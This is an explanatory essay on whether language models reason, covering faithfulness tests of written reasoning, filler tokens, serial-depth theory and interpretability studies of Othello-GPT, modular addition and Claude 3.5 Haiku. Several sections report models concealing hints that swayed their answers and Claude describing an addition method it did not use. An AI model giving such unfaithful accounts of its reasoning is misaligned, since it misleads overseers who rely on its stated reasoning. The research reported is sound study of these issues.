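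Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, argue against treating models' results on tests of human intelligence or personality as evidence that they have humanlike traits. This objection is sound where a test relies on facts about people. For example, an examiner can infer understanding from a good exam result partly because no student could have memorized every past paper, but a language model might have. The objection doesn't apply to giving people a test designed for models, which provides a human baseline. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, also propose describing what AI systems can do in relation to human cognitive abilities.

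### What a perfect score would leave open

If a model answers 300 questions on such a test without an error, its true error rate on questions of that kind could still be as high as 1 per cent, because a model with that rate would get all 300 right about one time in twenty. We also can't infer its error rate on other kinds of question from this result, because a model could have a sound procedure for school arithmetic and only shortcuts for medicine.

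A perfect score also rules out only the rival explanations that someone thought to test. The 2007 experiment on infants had several controls, but none dealt with the bounce. Similarly, the questions given to a model may contain a clue that no researcher has noticed. This becomes less likely as more people with different suspicions design tests, particularly if some expect the model to fail.

Even a test that excluded every shortcut would cover only half of the working definition of reasoning. It would show that the model's method carries over to new cases, but not that its answers depend on intermediate steps. To test that, researchers have to change a step and see whether the answer changes.

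## Is the reasoning a model writes out evidence that it reasons?

A reasoning model writes out what look like its intermediate steps, so researchers can change them. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a set of algebra problems. In the problem, 30 per cent of an invented people called the Huhulians own at least one TV, and 24 per cent of those owners have at least four. The model is asked what percentage of all Huhulians own at least four. It writes that 24 per cent of 30 per cent is 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072, and chooses 7.2 per cent.

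A model's written reasoning looks like direct evidence that it reasons because it resembles a pupil's working. A teacher who sees correct working usually concludes that the pupil didn't guess. This assumes that the answer depended on the working, and that the working accurately describes what produced the answer, which researchers call faithfulness. Either can be true without the other. Someone who lists the planets by reciting "My very educated mother just served us noodles" depends on the sentence, although it isn't about planets. A chess player who explains a move afterwards may describe the reasons accurately, but the move didn't depend on the explanation.

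Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that writing out text makes models more accurate, but the text isn't necessarily faithful to how they reach their answers, and much of it isn't useful. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought.

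### Changing the text to see whether the answer changes

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by having a language model insert a mistake into that reasoning, changing 24 per cent to 20. The tested model continued from there, calculated 6 per cent, and chose 4.67 per cent from the list of answers. The correct answer, 7.2 per cent, was slightly nearer to 6, so the model had not simply given an answer it already knew.

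They also cut the text off after each sentence, reworded it, or replaced it with dots. The text changed the model's final answer more than 60 per cent of the time on the algebra problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions. The model scored 28 per cent on the algebra without the text and 43 per cent with it, but 96 per cent either way on the easiest science questions. Rewording the text made little difference to accuracy, and dots gave no improvement over no text at all, so the benefit seems to have come from the content.

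That model wrote about four sentences per problem, and current reasoning models write far more. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, stopped three of them after every sentence and made them answer. A model's confidence in its final answer usually jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. Google's Gemma 4 typically reached this jump after 13 to 23 per cent of its text, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68 per cent, depending on the test. The researchers then altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61 per cent of runs when they altered numbers up to the jump, and in 95 per cent when they altered numbers after it.

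Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later text has little or no influence, even where the model appears to be checking its answer. But a person who checks a correct sum also ends up with the same answer, so a better test of a check is whether it catches an error. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered the steps before a correct check. In one example, the model used the check to recover the right answer, and in another it ignored the check.

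They also gave every step s a score for its effect on the final answer:

score(s) = ½ × (|N| + |S|)

N is the change in the probability of the final answer when the researchers alter the numbers in s and leave the earlier steps intact. S is the same change when they alter the earlier steps too. If altering s lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 in the first case and from 0.40 to 0.30 in the second, its score is 0.20, the average of the two drops. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35 per cent of those written by the much larger Kimi K2.6. Removing the lowest-scoring half of another model's steps barely affected its accuracy, but removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it. Much of the reasoning these models write is therefore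 padding, but some of it affects their answers.

#### Two ways to misread the result

If a model's answer survives a planted error, the model may have ignored the text or detected the error. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models solutions with planted errors. Arithmetic mistakes reduced small models' accuracy by 50 to 60 per cent and larger models' accuracy by much less. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests whether models recover by starting again from the question. When the researchers removed the question and left only the corrupted text, models, especially larger ones, still recovered the right answer in some cases, so they must have used the text to correct it.

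Even when corrupting the written reasoning changes a model's answer, the model may not have been using that reasoning to calculate. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) gave a small model worked solutions to school arithmetic problems. Corrupting the last third of each solution lowered the model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the closing statement of the answer and repeated the test, accuracy fell by only 4 points, so the first result mostly showed where the answer appeared rather than where the calculation took place. When Garcia put a wrong answer after correct steps, the accuracy of models with about 7 billion parameters fell to zero or close to it, but a model with 32 billion followed the wrong answer only about 1 per cent of the time. Garcia supplied the solutions, so the experiment shows how models read finished working and is weaker evidence of how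 they produce their own.

### Text that helps without making sense

In *Beyond Semantics*, Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a record of how an algorithm called A* searched it, and the correct path. A* repeatedly explores the square with the lowest total of distance travelled so far and estimated distance to the goal. Each line of the record is a definite operation, so a program can check every step a model writes and determine whether the record is a valid search of the maze.

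The researchers then shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the search of an unrelated one. They trained a model on these and compared it with others that had trained on correct records or on paths alone:

| Training data | New mazes of the familiar kind solved | Valid records among correct solutions | Unfamiliar cave-like mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | No records | 0.1% |
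| Correct records | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Shuffled records | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on shuffled records solved slightly more mazes than the one trained on correct records, although it never wrote a valid record. With a second type of training maze, the gap on cave-like mazes was much larger, with the shuffled-record model solving 95.4 per cent and the other 62.1 per cent. Reinforcement learning didn't make the records more likely to be valid. One model first trained on correct records went from solving 41 per cent of mazes to 64 per cent, while the share of its correct solutions that had valid records fell from 89 per cent to 52 per cent.

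So text can help a model even if it doesn't describe how the model found the answer. But the model that learned from shuffled records must have had some method for finding paths, because it solved most of a set of new mazes. The experiment doesn't show what that method was or why the records helped.

Writing text before answering can sometimes help a model even when the text has no content. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that models with suitable training did better on certain problems when they first produced a row of filler tokens, such as dots. The filler helped only on problems whose parts a model can calculate in parallel. Lanham and colleagues may have seen no benefit from dots because nobody had trained their model to use them.

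Kambhampati compares the intermediate text to mumbling words to yourself to jog your memory. He told Quanta Magazine that the words may hardly matter as long as they make the model more likely to retrieve something useful from its training. His group's paper *Position* (2025) argues that people should stop calling this text "reasoning" or "thinking". The maze results support his view about the meaning of the words, but they give less support to his view about retrieval, since nobody had stored the solutions to the new mazes.

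### Problems that force a model to use the text

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A layer can do many calculations at once, but one that needs another's result has to wait for a later layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that a transformer can therefore do only a limited number of calculations in sequence unless it writes something down. Each time it writes a token and reads it back, it can use all its layers again on the new result. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that with T written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that a logical circuit of size T can solve.

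Some long problems need few steps in sequence. You can add a hundred numbers in any order, so a network can take shortcuts, such as counting how often each number occurs. Rotations are harder because their order matters. If you tip a book forward and then turn it to the left, it ends up facing a different way than if you turn it first.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, used a puzzle about an object with 60 possible orientations. The model receives a list of rotations and has to name the final orientation, so a guess is right 1.7 per cent of the time. He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any method with a fixed number of sequential stages can reach. They prove that if someone replaces a transformer's written steps with anything that doesn't depend on their content, then:

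accuracy lost ≥ accuracy with the text − ceiling

For long lists of rotations, the ceiling is practically no better than guessing. Such results usually rest on a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, which *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) states for a similar problem.

The experiments matched the theory. Small transformers that wrote down the orientation after every rotation were right every time, for lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced that text with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5 and 1.9 per cent. Models trained to skip some of the intermediate orientations never did better than guessing. There are about 10²²⁷ possible lists of 128 rotations, so the models can't have memorized the answers. Their answers depend on intermediate steps, and the procedure carries over to new lists, so the models reason in the working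 sense, though the reasoning is very narrow and about as impressive as a program that multiplies.

He and colleagues gave the same puzzle, in words, to ordinary reasoning models. Qwen3-32B solved 62 per cent of lists of four rotations and 29 per cent of lists of eight, but no more than 3 per cent of either without its written reasoning. If it had made errors at a constant rate per rotation, it would have solved about 38 per cent of the lists of eight. On longer lists, it never solved more than 7.5 per cent. So it was using the text to follow a procedure, but the procedure became less reliable as the lists grew.

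They also erased the text that four open-weight models wrote for competition-style mathematics problems. This lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on one test, and Qwen3-32B lost 82 points on a harder one. No one knows the ceiling for these tests, but the models clearly hadn't known most of the answers before writing the text, since they could then have given them without it.

These figures don't show which sentences affected the answer. When He and colleagues kept the first quarter, half or three quarters of Qwen3-32B's text, it answered 13, 33 and 60 per cent of the harder problems correctly. The answer already appeared in the kept text for 16, 38 and 68 per cent of them. Shuffling the sentences made almost no difference, presumably because the model only had to find the one that stated the answer. This fits Garcia's finding about closing answers. It is also compatible with Zhao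 and colleagues' finding of decorative steps, since a model can depend on its text even when half of that text is unnecessary.

The theorem doesn't require the text to be readable or true. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating the tokens as carrying the state of a calculation from one pass through the network to the next, whatever they mean in English. If large mazes need many steps in sequence, then when a model solves them while writing invalid search records, those records must contain information about the maze in a form the checker doesn't detect.

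### Planting a hint to see whether the text mentions it

Faithfulness is harder to test because researchers usually don't know what produced an answer, so they supply a cause themselves. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) describes a typical version. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again, but begin with "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C." If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. If the model switches on 40 of 100 questions and mentions the professor in 10 of those 40, the researchers leave out the other 60 and report an acknowledgement rate of 25 per cent.

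Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), wording that suggested a particular answer strongly affected what the models chose, but they never mentioned it in their explanations. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that these models also often left out the hints they had used, with acknowledgement rates as low as 25 per cent.

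Young ran a larger test with 12 open-weight reasoning models and six kinds of misleading hint, and found 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The chain of thought contained a word related to the hint in 88 per cent of these cases, but the final answer shown to the user contained one in only 33 per cent, and neither contained one in 12 per cent.

Differences in method probably explain much of the gap between 25 and 88 per cent. Young counted a hint as acknowledged if the text contained any word from a short list, which for some hints included "pattern", "source" or "evaluation". Such words can easily appear for other reasons in a text thousands of tokens long. A model can also mention a hint and reject it. Young cites a companion study in which changing how acknowledgement was detected shifted the measured rate by up to 30 percentage points. Quoting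 any of these figures as the rate at which models are faithful would therefore be a mistake.

Zaman and Srivastava object to the test. By its standard, at least 80 per cent of the texts from their three small models were unfaithful. But when they replaced these texts with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60 per cent of cases for one model and type of hint. A text that leaves out the hint can still affect the answer, so they argue that many of these texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful. This is a good reason not to dismiss the whole text as fiction. But the text still omits the hint that changed the answer, so a reader can't rely on it to learn why the model chose C.

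Their other argument is weaker. When they had one model write 16 texts, the chance that at least one would mention the professor rose to nearly 90 per cent. But a model that mentions the professor in only 13 per cent of its texts would reach about that figure, since 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.89. Extra attempts hardly helped with the hints that didn't involve a person.

Models also write misleading text when nobody has planted anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions, such as a model arguing that X is bigger than Y and, when asked the reverse, that Y is bigger than X. The rate was 13 per cent for the worst model, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its reasoning mode. The lower rates are encouraging, but the test misses some unfaithful text, because a model can give consistent answers for reasons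 it never writes down.

Training that rewards only the final answer creates little incentive for faithful text. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that the chances of reinforcement learning encouraging faithful text were "not very high".

### From the text to the process

A model that switches to the professor's answer may have reasoned that professors are usually right, even if its text is unfaithful because it leaves this out. Models can also take several steps without writing anything. In He and colleagues' experiments, a transformer with eight layers kept track of about 110 rotations this way. Psychologists have found that people, too, misreport the reasons for their choices. So when a model's text is unfaithful, readers can't learn from it how the model reached its answer, but the model may still have reasoned.

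Sensible written reasoning is weak evidence that a model reasons, because a model that merely imitated the worked solutions in its training data would also write plausible steps. If a model that reasons writes sensible text with probability 0.95 and an imitator does so with probability 0.90, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so reading the text should hardly change anyone's mind.

*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that imitating people's step-by-step reasoning can produce new information, and so counts as reasoning. This is right when the imitated steps produce the answer. Someone who copies the method of long division from a textbook and gets the correct result for new numbers has worked it out. But the argument doesn't cover steps that a model adds after it has already settled on an answer, and only an experiment that changes the steps can distinguish the two cases.

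Even when the text produces the answer, it might do so only by helping the model remember, as Kambhampati suggests. Erasing the text would lower accuracy in that case too. Problems that the model can't solve from memory are a better test. There are more than 10¹⁴ possible lists of eight rotations, so recall can't plausibly explain how Qwen3-32B solved the ones it did.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance result "is reasoning like a human would", and that anyone could look at its chain of thought. But OpenAI released a summary, rewritten by two experts with the help of another model. Even the original text wouldn't be enough to settle the question, because to test whether the model's answer depends on the text, researchers have to alter the text and rerun the model, which OpenAI had not released.

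## What can be learned by looking inside a model?

A large model does billions of calculations to produce each token, and none of them appear in its text. Researchers who have the model's parameters can examine these calculations as well as the text. A claim that a model reasoned is partly a claim about its calculations, so studying them is the most direct way to test it. Researchers call this work mechanistic interpretability.

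### Reading activations and changing them

A network's parameters stay fixed after training, but each input produces its own set of intermediate numbers, called activations. Othello-GPT, for example, is a small model with eight layers, each of which passes on 512 activations for every token. Researchers can record all of these exactly, which nobody can do with a brain, but finding out what the numbers mean is hard.

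A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from the activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and answers yes if the total is positive:

w · x + b > 0

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is the constant. Researchers adjust w and b on labelled examples, then test the probe on new ones.

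A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. A doctor can estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the hand, but the child doesn't use those bones to know how old they are. Even when a network has random parameters and has learned nothing, its activations contain some information about the input. And a powerful probe may calculate the fact itself from more basic information in the activations.

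To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers need a causal intervention. They change some activations while the model is running and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. The prediction has to be specific, since almost any damage to a network will change its output somehow.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used the board game Othello to test whether a language model learns only surface statistics. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who holds each square, because one move can flip discs in several directions.

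Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "E3, D3, C5", and the model never received the board or the rules. On new games, its most probable next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without the games that open with C5, which are about a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02 per cent.

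They then trained probes to read the state of each square. The best ones were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. But these probes had two layers, so they could have done some of the calculation themselves, and linear probes did much worse. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained the linear probes' poor results in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Earlier probes had been trained to label discs "black" or "white", but Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so the relevant distinction is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes trained to label discs "mine" or "yours" were right up to 99.6 per cent of the time. A linear probe does too little calculation to work out the board from a list of moves, so the network had evidently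 worked it out already.

Li and colleagues also changed the model's activations in 1,000 test positions until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on a board with that square changed. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked just as well on positions that no legal game can reach, reducing the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorized replies to these positions, because no game in its training data could have contained them.

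This is strong evidence that Othello-GPT keeps track of a board and uses it to choose moves, but weaker evidence about how the model works out the board. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough by then, since most of the remaining empty squares are legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes later work that found many narrow rules in the network, including one that updates certain squares only when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. So the board may be accurate even though the model maintains it with many separate rules.

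Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found very similar board features in all of them, so the board representation is not peculiar to one small network.

### A network that learned to add on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reconstructed the whole method a network used to add numbers. They trained a transformer with a single layer to add on a "clock" with 113 positions, from 0 to 112. On this clock, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full turn. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did poorly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly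 100 per cent.

The method it had learned uses trigonometry:

1. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle goes round. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle.
2. It combines the two angles using a standard identity, cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
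3. For every possible answer c, it calculates cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise.
4. It repeats this on five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, adds up the results and picks the c with the highest total.

The method doesn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because angles repeat after a full turn. It needs several circles because the cosine is almost flat near its peak. On a single circle with k = 1, the wrong answer 14 would score 0.998 for 55 + 71, while the right answer, 13, would score 1. With the five circles above, counted equally, 13 scores 5 and 14 scores about −2.

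Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing all frequencies except those five made them slightly better. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons (units that each produce one activation) in the network's main calculating layer with simple trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

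They also traced how the method developed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized its training pairs. Over the next 8,000, it built the circular method, but its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. Then a penalty on large parameters removed the memorized answers, and accuracy on new pairs jumped. If 55 + 71 was among the training pairs, the network first recalled the answer, 13, and later calculated it. Its output was the same both times, so researchers could tell recall from calculation only by examining the internals.

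By the end of training, the network meets the working definition of reasoning, since its answer depends on intermediate steps and the procedure works for new pairs. But it can do only this task. Nanda and colleagues note that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits, which are groups of components that carry out a calculation together. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings produced apparently different circuits for the same task, and proposes that they share one abstract algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the trigonometric method in a model that generates images, so the method isn't limited to transformers trained on symbols.

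### Intermediate steps in Claude

Researchers built both of these networks as toys to study. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined a commercial product, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its neurons are hard to interpret because each one takes part in many unrelated jobs, so the team trained a substitute model that imitates Claude using 30 million "features", patterns of activity that often match a recognisable concept such as Texas. For a given prompt, they traced which features strengthened or weakened which others. They used this to form a hypothesis about Claude's method, then tested it by changing the activations in Claude itself.

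#### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorized a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. The traced features suggested that Claude did the latter. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and these combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

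Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland. Claude answered "Sacramento". If Claude had only been recalling a sentence about Dallas, there would be no reason for this change to produce California's capital, so the result has a high likelihood ratio. When the team instead suppressed the features for naming a capital in the original prompt, Claude no longer named a capital, although the "Texas" features remained active. The answer therefore depended on both sets of features, and not only on an association between a state and its capital.

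Claude recalled the two facts, but it got the answer by combining them, as people do when they answer this question. A more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" operated alongside the two-step one, so the answer didn't come from reasoning alone.

#### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

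These features affected the words in between as well as the last one. When the team suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. The team found signs of planning in only about half the poems they examined, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method missed it. But the result shows that a model trained to predict the next word can choose that word to fit another word it will write several words later.

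#### How Claude adds, and how it says it adds

Claude adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the team asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the same features had been active as before, so the description was false. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to add through a separate process. A reader who trusted Claude's explanation would have been right that it calculated the sum but wrong about the method.

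Claude also uses the fact about 6 and 9 outside arithmetic problems. The feature for this fact was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began in 1960. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995. When the team replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. This reuse is good evidence that part of Claude's method carries over to new cases, since nothing in the citation looks like a sum.

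### Arithmetic by thousands of narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reached a much less favorable conclusion about arithmetic in other models. It examined four models, including two versions of Meta's Llama 3, as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to account for most of its performance on each operation.

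Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and others when, for example, the first number was even. Each slightly raised the score of the answers that fitted its pattern, and the model answered 158 because many neurons raised that answer's score. The researchers could classify 91 per cent of the important neurons this way. When they switched off all the neurons for one type of pattern, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized answers.

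This mechanism looks much like the one in Claude, which also combines the approximate size of the answer with exact information about its last digit. The two teams disagree more about what to call the mechanism than about what happens inside the models. Nikankin and colleagues compared their models with an algorithm that never fails, while Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude with rote recall.

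The mechanism is far smaller than a table of answers would be. There are about 500,000 ways to add two whole numbers so that the total is no more than 1,000, and Llama handles most of those it gets right with about 3,200 neurons. The researchers traced wrong answers to rules that promoted the right answer too weakly. They also note that their models receive a number such as 226 as a single token, which makes a digit-by-digit method harder to learn, so models that receive each digit separately might add differently.

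### Does a bad route mean a bad map?

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and his colleagues found a different kind of weakness in transformers they had trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" and "NE". The best model predicted a legal turn about 99 per cent of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from its routes was incoherent and included streets that ran in physically impossible directions. They checked whether a model with the right map but a few copying errors could have produced this result, and concluded that it could not. Forcing detours also made the model much less reliable.

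The researchers had inferred the map from the model's behaviour. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for it in the same model's activations. From these they could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They then "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the pattern for its current intersection and adding the pattern for another near the destination. In 200 test cases, the model chose the correct turn from the new intersection 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they used the patterns for random intersections.

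So the model had a good map but sometimes lost its place on it. The patterns for thousands of intersections overlap, and on long routes the signal for the correct one weakens until another can become stronger. The model then picks a turn that would be legal at the wrong intersection. The earlier check hadn't ruled out this kind of error because it looked for miscopied turns. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout the journey, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent.

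But the good map depended on the training data. The model that had one trained on random wandering. Models that trained on shortest routes, or on slightly altered shortest routes, did much worse:

| Training routes | Intersections identified reliably | Next intersection identified correctly | Test routes without an illegal turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% |
| Altered shortest | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
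| Random wandering | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% |

The original verdict may well be right about the models trained on shortest routes, but it was wrong about the one trained on random wandering, whose poor performance on a hard test had hidden a real ability. Mitchell's distinction between performance and competence therefore matters inside a network too.

#### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained on the paths of planets had learned Newton's mechanics. The model predicted the paths very accurately. They then gave it a small amount of new information and examined how it extrapolated. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have easily predicted the forces on the planets. Instead, its predictions fitted a nonsensical law of force.

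This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require learning the underlying law, but weaker evidence against reasoning. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, and he certainly reasoned. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses this comparison to examine why gravitational forces didn't emerge in the network, even after training on 20 billion tokens, and what built-in tendencies would lead a network to learn them. A model that has learned only the shapes of orbits may still calculate the next position step by step, but it couldn't reliably predict what would happen if, say, a star suddenly doubled in mass.

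### Telling a procedure from a set of rules

A general procedure and a bag of rules can both rely on memorization. The school method of addition uses memorized sums, but it is general because it works for numbers of any length. A method that needs new rules for each range of numbers will fail on numbers outside the ranges its rules cover.

Researchers can test this difference by removing components. Removing part of a general procedure should harm nearly all answers, while removing part of a narrow rule should harm only a few. The network that adds on a circle behaves like a general procedure, because each of its five frequencies contributes to every sum. Llama falls in between, since switching off one type of rule did the most harm to the problems it covered but also did some harm to others.

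Another test is to ask the model to add numbers beyond its training range. Llama's rules for numbers up to 1,000 would be of little direct use for adding twenty-digit numbers. But a reasoning model can write out a long sum column by column, so that each step needs only a small sum. A collection of rules that handles small sums well could support a general procedure that exists partly in the text the model writes. Anyone who examined only the activations behind a single answer would miss that procedure.

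Large models appear to contain both kinds of mechanism. Beckmann and Queloz describe work by Merullo and colleagues, who separated the parameters that matter across many inputs from those that matter only for a few. Removing the specialised parameters largely suppressed word-for-word recitation and the recall of facts, but left logical reasoning mostly intact. If the model only recited, its logical reasoning should have collapsed too.

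A model can have a sound procedure and still not follow it. Beckmann and Queloz report that researchers found a circuit that handles syllogisms correctly, but associations with the subject matter could overwhelm it. A model was less likely to accept a valid argument from "all apples are vegetations" and "all vegetations are institutions" than one about edible fruit. People make similar mistakes, but Beckmann and Queloz think people are better able to override them. They call a language model a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel with little central control. They therefore argue that even broad success doesn't show that a model relies on sound principles, and that a sound circuit found in a model may still be overridden on the next question.

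### How much of a large model can researchers explain?

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude, and that they published cases where it had succeeded. They say that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their substitute model imitates Claude imperfectly. It also leaves out how Claude selects which earlier words to draw on, a step that was important in at least one of their examples.

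The successful cases show that language models sometimes use intermediate steps. They are not a fair sample, though, so they don't show how often Claude uses such steps. The method may work best when Claude's calculation is simple or matches a concept that people already have. Nikankin and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own study, because they sorted neurons into types that people had defined. If a model used a general method that no person would recognise, it could look like noise or a set of unrelated rules.

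The newer work gives a more complete account of much simpler systems. The taxi model has the same design as the largest version of GPT-2, but its world consists of only 4,516 intersections and eight directions. Beckmann and colleagues assigned 93.5 per cent of the model's illegal turns on their main test to four kinds of failure. They also found that, during training, a smaller version learned which turns were legal and roughly which way to go before it could determine its exact location. They cite a 2026 study by Lepori and colleagues, which found that language models can form a representation from material in the prompt and then fail to use it. So in a larger model, too, finding a representation doesn't guarantee that it affects the answer.

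Neither the taxi study nor the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku follows a reasoning model through a long solution. Tracing "Austin" meant explaining one token, but a model can use millions of tokens on a difficult proof. Researchers probably don't need to explain every token, just as biologists can understand digestion without tracking each molecule. If a transcript showed a decisive idea, such as the number of links in the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof, researchers at the company could look for the intermediate concepts behind it and alter them, as they did with Texas. That would be much better evidence about the proof than findings about how a smaller model names state capitals.

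### Would this count as understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz think findings like these already support saying that models understand, if people specify which kind of understanding they mean. They define understanding something as grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels. Conceptual understanding means connecting different appearances of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting facts and keeping them up to date, as Othello-GPT does with its board. Principled understanding means replacing many separate facts with a rule that generates them, as the network did for addition on a circle.

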